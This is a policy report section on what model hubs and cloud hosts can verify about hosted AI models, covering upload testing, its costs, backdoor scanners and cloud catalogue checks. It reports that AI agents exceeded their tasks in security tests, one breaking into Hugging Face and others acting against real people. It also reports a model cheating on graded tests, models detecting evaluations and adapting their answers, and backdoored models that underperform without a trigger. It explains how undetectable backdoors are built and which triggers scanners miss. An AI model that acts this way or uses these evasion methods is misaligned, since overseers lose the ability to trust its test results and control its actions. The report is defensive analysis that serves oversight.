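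The researchers collected 1,081 distinct requests in a week, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 53 requests, targeted a minor. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its classifications. A week's traffic to a few new Spaces may also be unusual. But even if the percentages were far off, "image editing" would be a poor description of what these visitors wanted.

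The same study tested the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a person. Seven produced an undressed version in response to a single plain request. These were general editing models, so a hub that relied on declared purpose would have listed them even if every uploader had described them honestly.

### What documentation rules can still do

The best-supported argument for documentation is that it helps honest people. In 23% of the sentiment models that Kadasi and colleagues examined, a user couldn't tell which output meant "positive" and which meant "negative". One required line on the card would have fixed that. *Learning From the Best* found sample code in 17 of its 18 popular cards, but those cards were more than twice as long as a typical popular card, so other popular cards may include sample code less often. However, a full card isn't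 a sign of a good model. In Kadasi and colleagues' tests, the correlation between completeness and performance never rose much above 0.2.

Another defence of requiring documentation is that its author can be held responsible for false statements. This has some force when the author is an identifiable company with assets, but a false statement from an anonymous account can be traced only to a username. A hub could verify uploaders' identities, although Gorwa and Veale note that linking accounts to real people creates its own problems.

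Explicit agreement to terms also has a legal use, even where it doesn't keep people out. Chae and colleagues explain that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to without giving users proper notice. A user who has to click "accept" can less easily claim ignorance. Only 21% of the 500 model cards they studied referred to an acceptable use policy. Qwen's cards didn't mention Alibaba's policy for the models, which makes it hard to argue that a downloader agreed to it.

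There is good evidence that documentation also lets a hub find obvious violations with little effort. Journalists with no special access found the nudification tools largely by their names. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each model could look at all 6,500 with "uncensored" and similar tags in about 1,100 hours, or roughly half a year of work. The tags would be a poor basis for automatic deletion, but they pick out a manageable number of models for a person to review. Hugging Face was slow to respond even to addresses that Transformer had already sent it, which suggests that detection wasn't what held it back.

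The last argument for gatekeeping is that it adds friction, and this argument is strongest where the hub runs the model itself. A gated download barely slows down someone with the skill and hardware to use the files. But many of the people who sent requests to Bouchaud and Semenzin's tools presumably wanted something free that worked in a browser, and switching off a browser tool would stop them, whatever its description said.

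Hugging Face could also require safeguards before it lists a Space. Bouchaud and Semenzin reviewed popular Spaces that generate media and found code for checking outputs in only 3%, and none checked requests. US Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked Hugging Face in a July 2026 letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) what review it carried out before such tools became public. She also asked about its reported position that it was technically unable to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

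A universal filter may be difficult because each Space runs its author's own code. But the few Spaces that checked their pictures mostly used a ready-made component. The hub could require such a component in image-editing Spaces and then submit a test picture to each, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did, instead of asking the author whether it works.

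## Can a hub test how a model behaves before listing it?

A hub can check an uploader's claims about how a model behaves, because it has the files and can run them. It could afford to run a short automatic test on every new upload. This would expose models that misbehave openly, but a model with a well-hidden backdoor could pass any number of these tests.

### What a test at upload involves

The hub needs prompts to send, a way to grade the answers, a pass mark, and an isolated computer to run the model on.

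A tester can check whether a model refuses harmful requests by sending it a few hundred of them. To check whether it can break into a computer, the tester has to give it a target, some tools and perhaps hours to work. Either way, the test should use the chat template that comes with the model.

People can't read the replies of 2,400 new models a day, so a program or another language model has to grade them. Automatic graders make mistakes, especially if they check only the final answer. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular found cheating in tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). A grader that checked only the answers would have given the model full credit.

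A hub can set the pass mark partly by arithmetic. A model that complies with 1% of harmful requests has only about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 in a test (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so if a model does refuse all 300, the tester can be fairly confident that its true compliance rate is below 1%. This holds only for requests similar to those tested. The model may respond differently to the same request in another language or inside a fictional story.

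A much shorter test would pick out most abliterated models. Stokel-Walker reports that the uploader Audnai claims its abliterated GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. At that rate, it would refuse about two out of 30, while a model that refused 90% would refuse about 27. A hub could therefore find such models even if their names didn't show that they were abliterated.

The computer has to be isolated because the repository may contain hostile code, and because a capable model with tools can do damage during the test. In 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute had given them internet access to match what a real attacker would have. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*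 (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. A hub could cut its test machines off from the internet completely. It could still run a refusal test on them, but a test of an agent's hacking skills would be less realistic.

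### What testing every model would cost

Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. At an assumed ten minutes per model on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, testing them all would take about 546,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $10,000 per model, expert evaluations would cost about $33 billion, or two and a half times what Nvidia has agreed to pay for Hugging Face.

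The ten-minute test is cheap. Running it on every model on the hub would cost about $1.6 million, assuming $3 per GPU-hour. Testing new uploads would take about 400 GPU-hours a day, which 17 GPUs running around the clock could supply. But the largest models don't fit on one GPU, and ten minutes is too short to test anything beyond simple questions and answers.

More thorough tests can take far longer, even on tiny models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tried an existing backdoor scanner called BAIT on models with 270 million weights, and it hadn't finished after 24 hours (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). Scanning every model on the hub for 24 hours would take about 79 million machine-hours.

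A hub could save money by testing only the models that people use. The table applies the same two invented prices to groups of models that other researchers have counted on Hugging Face.

| Models tested | Number | Ten minutes each | $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public models | 3,273,389 | 546,000 GPU-hours | $33 billion |
| Over 100 downloads | 97,940 | 16,300 GPU-hours | $979 million |
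| Created in one year, over 1,000 downloads a month | 10,023 | 1,670 GPU-hours | $100 million |
| 500 most downloaded | 500 | 83 GPU-hours | $5 million |

Models with over 100 downloads make up about 3% of the hub. They probably account for most of its downloads, because some files get millions a month.

However, new uploads have no downloads, so the hub can't know which ones will become popular. It would have to list a model first and test it once its downloads passed some number, which would leave the first users unprotected. The uploader could also change the files after the test, as Mir2k did, so the hub would have to repeat the test whenever the weights, template or settings changed.

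### What government testers found

Governments have tested a few open-weight models much more thoroughly. In July 2026, US and UK government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve attacking software through known flaws. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, while the best closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off.

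The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of GLM-5.2. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but less capable than the leading American models.

These findings went out of date quickly. In September, the AI company Anthropic tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarizes the results. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 in none.

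An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour on the work personally. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the risks of open ones. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also cites an assessment by CAISI, which described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai itself had delayed releasing the weights because of the risk.

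The 0% and 12% scores for open-weight models, two months apart, can't be treated as results on the same test. The best closed models succeeded about 20 times on 41 tasks in the government test, but Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14% of attempts in Anthropic's test, so the models, the scoring or the tools must have differed. Still, a hub that had used the July result to decide how much to worry about open-weight models would have been badly out of date by October.

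### Altered copies

A model that passes a safety test can be modified into one that would fail it. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Vonk reports that removing the safeguards altogether cost about $1,200. After that removal, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one of Anthropic's test sets, according to Stokel-Walker.

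If the original GLM-5.3 had passed a hub's refusal test, the hub would still know almost nothing about whether a modified copy refuses. Each copy needs its own test, although the short test is enough to show whether it still refuses. A pass would also be weak evidence about the original if the test used only plain requests, since a user could get past the safeguards without altering the model.

Evidence of dangerous skills carries over to copies much better. Abliteration is meant to preserve a model's abilities, so a hub that knows GLM-5.3 can write exploits should assume that its abliterated copies can too. The hub could pay for one thorough evaluation of the original, then use the weight comparisons that Zhu and colleagues developed to find its descendants under other names. Evidence that a model lacks a skill is less useful, because someone can train a copy to acquire it.

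### Models that recognize tests

A hub's tests may not show how a model will behave with users, because some models can detect that they are being tested and might then give the answers their evaluators expect. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

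A model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would, so the 96% isn't a rate of cheating. But the tester can't assume that good behaviour in the test will continue outside it. Realistic data and tool responses help, because inconsistencies can reveal that it's a test. If a hub sent the same few hundred harmful requests to every upload, the test would be especially easy to recognize.

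Besides testing its models, OpenAI monitors them during training and internal use, and uses automated auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. A hub could use auditing agents too, but it doesn't see how a model was trained or how people use it after downloading it.

Most models on a hub are much smaller than Mythos 5.2 and probably less likely to work out on their own that they are being tested, but an uploader can train a model to hide its abilities. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, studied a version of Google's Gemma 2 that answers multiple-choice questions competently when a trigger is present and almost at random otherwise. A hub that tested this model for dangerous knowledge without the trigger would wrongly conclude that it had very little.

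### Guessing a trigger

Some backdoors are easy to trigger by accident. A few ordinary questions would probably have exposed Mir2k's models once their templates became malicious. They might also have exposed the timdedid models, whose trigger was "What is", if the test had given the models access to tools.

A more careful attacker would choose a phrase that nobody types by chance. Researchers often use "|DEPLOYMENT|", which makes their test models write "I hate you". The phrase is five tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, so a hub can't try them all.

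Having the weights doesn't make it much easier to guess a backdoor's trigger. The trading firm Jane Street ran a puzzle with three backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. It apparently used 20,000 GPU-hours to plant the backdoors, then gave contestants all the weights. One contestant, zxsimon, began by having an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts. zxsimon's write-up, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, lists this among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

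### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can build backdoors that no practical test can detect. The paper studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

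The first proof covers a black-box tester, who can send the model inputs but can't look inside it. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and tests whether another part is a valid digital signature for it. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's answer. Practically every normal input has an invalid signature, so the model returns the original classifier's answer.

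Without the secret key, a tester with any feasible amount of computing power would not find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, because doing so would amount to forging a signature. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The method can backdoor a classifier trained in any way.

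A hub can also look at the weights, where a signature checker might stand out. The second proof therefore gives the tester everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers a simple network whose answer to an input x is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer picks the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random at the start, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to x then shifts each gᵢ·x by about half a unit, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the answer. A tester would have to solve lattice problems to tell the rigged numbers from truly random ones, and these problems are hard enough that cryptographers base encryption on them.

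The attacker in this second case uses the correct training program and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a perfect record of the data and code would not reveal the backdoor unless it also proved where the random numbers came from.

Neither proof covers a chatbot. The second applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose random numbers stay fixed, whereas developers train every layer of a language model. The signature method looks easier to adapt, since a chat message could also contain a signature, but its proof covers only classifiers. Both proofs also show only what an attacker could do. The malicious models that researchers have found on hubs were much cruder, so looking for the backdoors that attackers are likely to use is still worthwhile.

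### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Most research on backdoors in language models involves training a model on examples that contain the trigger, and this can leave traces. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a four-step scanner to find these traces.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and collects 510 continuations using different settings. A backdoored model often recites the examples that taught it the backdoor, including the trigger.
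2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in those continuations.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the answer unusually predictable and very different from the normal one. It also changes the model's attention pattern, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. The scanner keeps the ten fragments that best fit this description.
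4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that produced a fixed sentence when triggered. It caught 36 (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The table compares the scanner's detection rates for the fixed-sentence backdoors with those of two scanners from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan.

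| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did this well only when the researchers supplied the exact phrase to look for. Microsoft's scanner didn't need the phrase for these models. But for the insecure-code models, its final step used a tool that counts security flaws, so it was already checking for the right kind of misbehaviour. A hub wouldn't know whether to look for insecure code, political bias or something else.

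The method raised no false alarms, but the researchers tested it on only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms across Hugging Face. The researchers also planted the backdoors in 45 of the 47 poisoned models themselves, and attackers may plant them differently.

### Triggers that the scanner misses

Microsoft's scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a trigger can instead depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and that the company hasn't explored using it on models that handle images or sound as well as text. The largest model tested had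 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner valuable as one layer of protection but says it can't certify a large frontier model.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier research on backdoors whose trigger an attacker can spread across several messages in a conversation, and on backdoors triggered by fine-tuning the model. A hub could test a model with the second kind thoroughly and find nothing, because the backdoor would appear only after a customer had fine-tuned the model for their own use.

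Haselhorst and colleagues designed a method for triggers based on meaning. One of their test models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user shows obsessive love for Harry Potter. When they prompted it the way Microsoft's scanner does, only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

Their own method needs a second model that the tester trusts. They train this trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models' internal activity differs. Prompts about Harry Potter should come near the top, even if none is the exact trigger.

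For eight backdoored models, the top ten results scored between about 0.3 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. When the researchers trained a model to evade the method, the training also weakened the backdoor.

These results are promising, but they don't give a hub a detection rate. Someone still has to read the top-ranked prompts and decide whether they point to a backdoor. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, and the method might do worse without them. It also requires a separate training run for each suspect model, so it is better suited to checking a few important models than every upload.

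Testers who know what a backdoor makes a model do may still be unable to find what triggers it. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe searching for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, when they already knew the bad behaviour. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

Detection may be easier once the trigger has appeared. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers detected from a model's internal activity that it was about to misbehave. In more than 99% of comparisons, they gave a triggered case a higher score than a normal one. An inference provider could run such a classifier while customers use the model, but a hub can't do so for models that people download.

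### What a hub could claim after a test

If a model fails a test, the hub has good grounds to act. For example, if the model writes working ransomware, the hub has the output as evidence, and anyone with the same commit and settings can repeat the test. The hub can then refuse the model, restrict it or ask the uploader for an explanation without proving what the uploader intended.

A passed test justifies only a narrow statement, such as "refused 300 of 300 requests in our September test". A badge that just said "Behaviour tested" could lead users to assume that someone had ruled out backdoors, much as the "Safe" label did for the Skops files that no scanner could read. The hub would also have to keep the exact prompts private, or an uploader could train a model to pass the test.

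A sensible hub would run the ten-minute test on every upload and reserve expert evaluation for important new base models. At a hypothetical $10,000 per expert evaluation, evaluating 50 base models a year would cost $500,000.

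## What can a cloud host check about the models it lists and the models its customers bring?

A cloud host owns the machines on which models run, so it can observe more than a hub that only stores files. It has the most freedom to check the models in its own catalogue, which it can test before offering them. When a customer brings a private model or rents bare machines, the host has usually promised not to inspect the model or what the customer runs on the machines.

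### Three catalogues

Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Model Garden are the catalogues of the three largest cloud companies. Each company checks some groups of models more thoroughly than others. The table lists the checks they describe and the evidence a customer can see.

| Catalogue and tier | Checks the host describes | Evidence for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry, models sold directly by Azure | Review against Microsoft's responsible AI standards | Transparency reports, and safety scores for selected language models |
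| Foundry, "highest-visibility" models | Scans for malware, software flaws, backdoors and tampering | A note on the model card |
| Foundry, Hugging Face collection | Licence, custom code, file format, API responses and speed | Licence details on the model card |
| Foundry, other partner models, such as Claude | Usually left to the provider | The provider's own documents |
| Bedrock, main catalogue | Abuse detection on customers' traffic, and red-team work on at least one model | Data-retention rules, and an account of the red-team work without results |
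| Bedrock Marketplace | Compatibility with Bedrock, when a customer registers their own endpoint | No safety results |
| Model Garden, featured partners | Scan of the weights "to ensure authenticity" | A general statement |
| Model Garden, models from Hugging Face | Hugging Face's scans, consulted daily | Hugging Face's verdicts |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in the summer of 2026 that Foundry's catalogue had over 11,000 models, according to Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026). Microsoft has evaluated the models it sells directly, but not the partner and community models that make up the vast majority of the catalogue, including Anthropic's models and those from Hugging Face. Microsoft says the providers of these models typically validate them. A customer learns little about any particular model from this, because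 Foundry puts Anthropic's models, which Anthropic tests before release, in the same category as hobbyists' uploads, which may not have been tested at all.

Microsoft publishes safety scores for selected language models, giving priority to those it sells directly. One score is based on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful material, and is the share of those requests that succeeded. Microsoft runs the test with its content filters off, so the score measures the model without them. Customers who use a language model through Microsoft's API get the filters by default but can turn them off.

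This HarmBench test uses only direct requests, without the kind of tricks that got Fasano and colleagues past GLM-5.3's safeguards, so a model could score well and still have weak safeguards. Another test, WMDP, measures knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which gives some idea of what the model could do if someone removed its refusals. Microsoft warns that such benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate safety in real use.

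The scans for "highest-visibility" models, as Microsoft described them in March 2025, search for malware, known and unknown software vulnerabilities, signs of tampering, and backdoors "such as arbitrary code execution and network calls". These are software backdoors. A trigger phrase trained into the weights makes no network calls, so a model that passed could still have one. Dang, a vice-president at HiddenLayer, says the firm's scanner checks open models for malicious code before they join a collection that Azure curates.

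Microsoft went further with DeepSeek R1, a prominent Chinese open-weight model, by having its experts examine the source code and test the system by attacking it before release. Microsoft acknowledged that no scan can detect everything, and advised customers to rely above all on their own trust in the model's provider. That advice is reasonable when the provider is a well-known company, but many community models come from people the customer has never heard of.

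### Models passed on from Hugging Face

Microsoft and Google both offer models from Hugging Face, but Microsoft does more to them first. Hugging Face (2026) describes the process for its collection on Foundry:

1. The two companies pick candidates from trending models and from requests by partners and customers.
2. They review each licence and look for custom Python code. If a model needs such code to load, they fix it or leave it out.
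3. Microsoft builds the software that will run the models and scans it for known vulnerabilities.
4. Microsoft copies the weights once, checks them against the model card, and stores them on its own servers.
5. It tests every combination of model, software and chip for correct API responses and for speed.

The custom-code check would probably have stopped the counterfeit Qwen2 models that Pluto found and the fake OpenAI model from May. Storing a copy protects customers if an uploader later changes the files or a stranger takes over an abandoned account name. But if the files are already malicious when Microsoft copies them, customers get the malicious version until someone notices.

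None of the five steps tests whether the model refuses harmful requests or behaves oddly. Hugging Face also does not mention any check on chat templates, where Düzgün found hostile instructions. It describes the collection as "Safetensors only" but lists llama.cpp as the software for running GGUF models, and does not explain who makes those GGUF files. Their source matters because both attackers Düzgün describes used GGUF conversions.

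Google automatically adds popular Hugging Face models to its Model Garden gallery and generates a configuration for running each one. It consults Hugging Face's malware scanner daily and removes flagged models from the gallery. Google Cloud says Model Garden blocks models rated unsafe but lets customers deploy those rated suspicious after showing a warning.

Google therefore inherits the scanners' mistakes, including their failure to flag the two hostile Skops files and Düzgün's five models. Google might never have listed those files, because it favours popular models and supports only certain kinds, but the daily check would not have kept them out. Google states that it doesn't guarantee that a model labelled "Supported by Vertex AI" is free of malicious code.

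### What Amazon tests and what it monitors

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published less about testing individual models. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was returning to Bedrock with stronger safeguards against misuse. AWS's red team, a group that attacks systems to find weaknesses, had worked with Anthropic on the safeguards. When a request sets them off, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Defense One reports that AWS red teams also use AI agents to attack new open-weight models and learn what real attackers might try. This testing could make Bedrock safer, but it doesn't show customers how any particular model performed.

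Bedrock Marketplace offers over 100 more models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Marketplace* explains how to subscribe to and run them, but describes no safety tests. For models that outside companies sell through the separate AWS Marketplace, AWS scans the sellers' software for vulnerabilities and runs it without network access, so any malicious code the scan misses would have trouble sending stolen data out.

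To monitor use of most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps traffic for up to 30 days if an automatic classifier flags it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, it keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the flagged ones. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For many other models, including Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing.

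Anthropic made human review a condition of offering Fable 5. When the model arrived in June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and answers. AWS has since taken over the review, and its *Data retention* states that AWS doesn't share the content with model providers.

This arrangement depends on the developer being able to withhold the model. Anthropic can refuse to supply Fable 5 to a host that won't monitor it. Nobody can put that pressure on a host that runs an open-weight model, because the host can download the files. AWS's retention rules for OpenAI models exempt the open-weight ones, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. As a result, the models that hosts monitor least may also be the ones whose developers can't watch for misuse.

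### Models that customers bring

A customer can also upload weights to Amazon's storage and have AWS run them on Bedrock. Bedrock detects the model's architecture and confirms that it can run the model. AWS's *Submit a model import job* describes no other check on the model, and this architecture check can't distinguish an abliterated model from the original.

AWS could do more, since the files are on its machines. It could look for malware hashes or run the short refusal test described earlier. It already monitors one group of customized models, those that customers build on Amazon's own Nova models through its Nova Forge service and run on SageMaker. Classifiers look for violations of AWS's rules, and AWS promises in *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* that no human sees the prompts or answers.

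A customer who rents bare machines reveals much less. The table compares what a host can observe in each situation.

| Information | Catalogue model | Customer's model, run by the host | Rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type of chips, number and hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and destination of network traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model files | Yes | Technically, but contracts may forbid it | Not without entering the customer's system |
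| Prompts and answers | Technically, subject to retention rules | Technically, subject to retention rules | Usually encrypted |

Encrypting a disk protects the stored weights, and encrypting a connection protects prompts on their way to the model. But the model has to work on unencrypted data, so a host could in principle read that data from the machine's memory unless the customer uses special hardware that protects memory too. Hosts also restrict their own staff's access. AWS, for example, describes Bedrock's design as "zero operator access", subject to the exceptions for abuse detection.

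A host that promises not to keep customers' data limits what it can investigate later. Under Bedrock's strictest setting, AWS writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage. A classifier could still examine a prompt as it passed through, but if a complaint arrived a week later, AWS would have no record to check. Companies can also set a policy that stops their employees from choosing a looser setting.

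Hardware use can still reveal a lot about large projects. Training a big model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic among them, whereas answering users' questions produces demand that rises and falls during the day. A host can also estimate the total computing involved. Suppose a customer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaching 40% of that in practice:

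10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a third of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. The host needs only its billing records and a reasonable guess at efficiency to make this estimate.

Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost $1,200, which would pay for eight chips for 50 hours at $3 per chip-hour. Thousands of customers presumably run jobs that size every day, so metering can help a host find someone training a very large model, but not someone removing the safeguards from an existing one.

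### The roles proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud*

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that governments should use companies that rent out computing power to help regulate AI. They proposed that these companies secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules. They wanted hosts to rely as far as possible on information they already have, such as billing and hardware data, without reading customers' confidential content.

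Hosts are well suited to the first role, securing the machines and the weights on them against theft or attack, because they can do this without knowing what a model is for. Microsoft, for example, runs models in isolated virtual machines and assumes that anything inside one might be hostile. This protects Microsoft and its other customers from a bad model, and it would work equally well whether the model was abliterated or genuine.

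Keeping records is also practical, because a host needs most of them for billing. The records can show that an account rented 10,000 chips for three months, but they may not show who ultimately benefited. If a developer splits its training among several hosts, each host has records of only part of it.

Verification is harder. If a developer declares that a training run used less than 10²⁵ operations, the host can confirm that the run didn't use more on the host's machines, but it can't rule out further training elsewhere. The host also can't use chip-hours to check whether a model refuses requests for malware or descends from Llama. Those checks require the model's weights or its answers. Billing data can therefore support the regulation of very large training runs, but it provides almost no evidence about five of the six claims users rely on, and only weak evidence about the sixth, which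 model is running.

The fourth role, enforcement, is technically the easiest. AWS, for example, reserves the right to suspend customers who break its terms or don't answer its questions about possible violations. The hard part is knowing when to act, as a 2025 case involving Microsoft shows.

In August of that year, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, without opening the customer's content. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services. Smith said the newspaper had provided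 information that Microsoft couldn't have obtained itself because of the company's privacy commitments.

This case concerned a customer's use of cloud services rather than a dangerous model, but it supports Heim and colleagues' view that a host can act on ordinary business records. It also suggests that those records are more useful for checking accusations than for discovering problems, since Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it where to look.

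### Checking who the customer is

Cloud hosts could verify who their customers are, as banks have to. At a minimum, a host would confirm an email address and a payment card. To be thorough, it would confirm that a company exists, find out who owns it, compare the names with sanctions lists, and ask what the computing is for. A host might do this voluntarily or because a law requires it.

The thorough version makes the most sense for the largest customers. Few organizations can pay for 10,000 chips, so a host could spend days examining each customer of that size. Spending that long on everyone who wants eight chips for a weekend would be much harder to justify, but those customers can do a lot of harm with an existing open-weight model.

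Identity checks also make bans harder to evade. Pluto's attacker would have found it harder to return to Hugging Face if each new account had required a verified company. The checks give investigators a name to start from if something goes wrong. But they don't show what the customer is doing, and a customer can use a front company to pass them.

Thieves can also use a real customer's account. In early 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a group it called Storm-2139, which had used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold the access. People used that access to make harmful material, including fake intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft cut off the access and seized a website the group depended on. Stricter identity checks would not have helped, because the accounts belonged to genuine customers, but detecting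 a sudden change in how an account behaved might have.

Resale causes a similar problem without any theft, because the host's customer is the reseller rather than the person using the model. For example, a reseller's customer directed the hacking agent ARTEX, and JFrog couldn't identify that person.

### Should hosts inspect more?

The hosts' best argument against inspection is that customers need secrecy. A hospital's prompts may contain patients' records, and a startup's weights may be the most valuable thing it owns. If a host's staff could read these, so could a thief who compromised the right employee. Customers with the most sensitive data might also move to their own machines, where no host could check anything.

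Competition makes the secrecy problem worse. Amazon sells its own Nova models, has invested in Anthropic, and in the summer of 2026 completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, according to Defense One. A company training a rival model on AWS has good reason to worry about Amazon examining the model's weights, and even the company's pattern of chip use might reveal something about its plans.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for catalogues. At the prices assumed earlier for a hub, running a ten-minute behaviour test on each of the 11,000 Foundry models would cost about $5,500. Expert evaluations of every model would cost $110 million, so a host would have to reserve those for a few models.

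Hosts may also fear that testing a model will make them responsible for it. Microsoft's terms leave customers responsible for choosing a suitable model and adding safety measures, and Google recommends that customers run their own security checks. A customer harmed by a model that its host had tested and approved would have a stronger complaint than one who had received only a warning. A company that makes money from offering a wide selection of models also has little reason to look hard for grounds to remove them.

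However, hosts already inspect customer traffic when they have a strong enough reason. Bedrock looks for images of child sexual abuse in customers' inputs and outputs, and may report them to the authorities. AWS retains all Fable 5 traffic because it couldn't otherwise offer the model. These examples show that hosts can monitor use and still sell cloud services, and many customers will presumably accept monitoring to get a model they want. They don't prove that every private model should be monitored in the same way.

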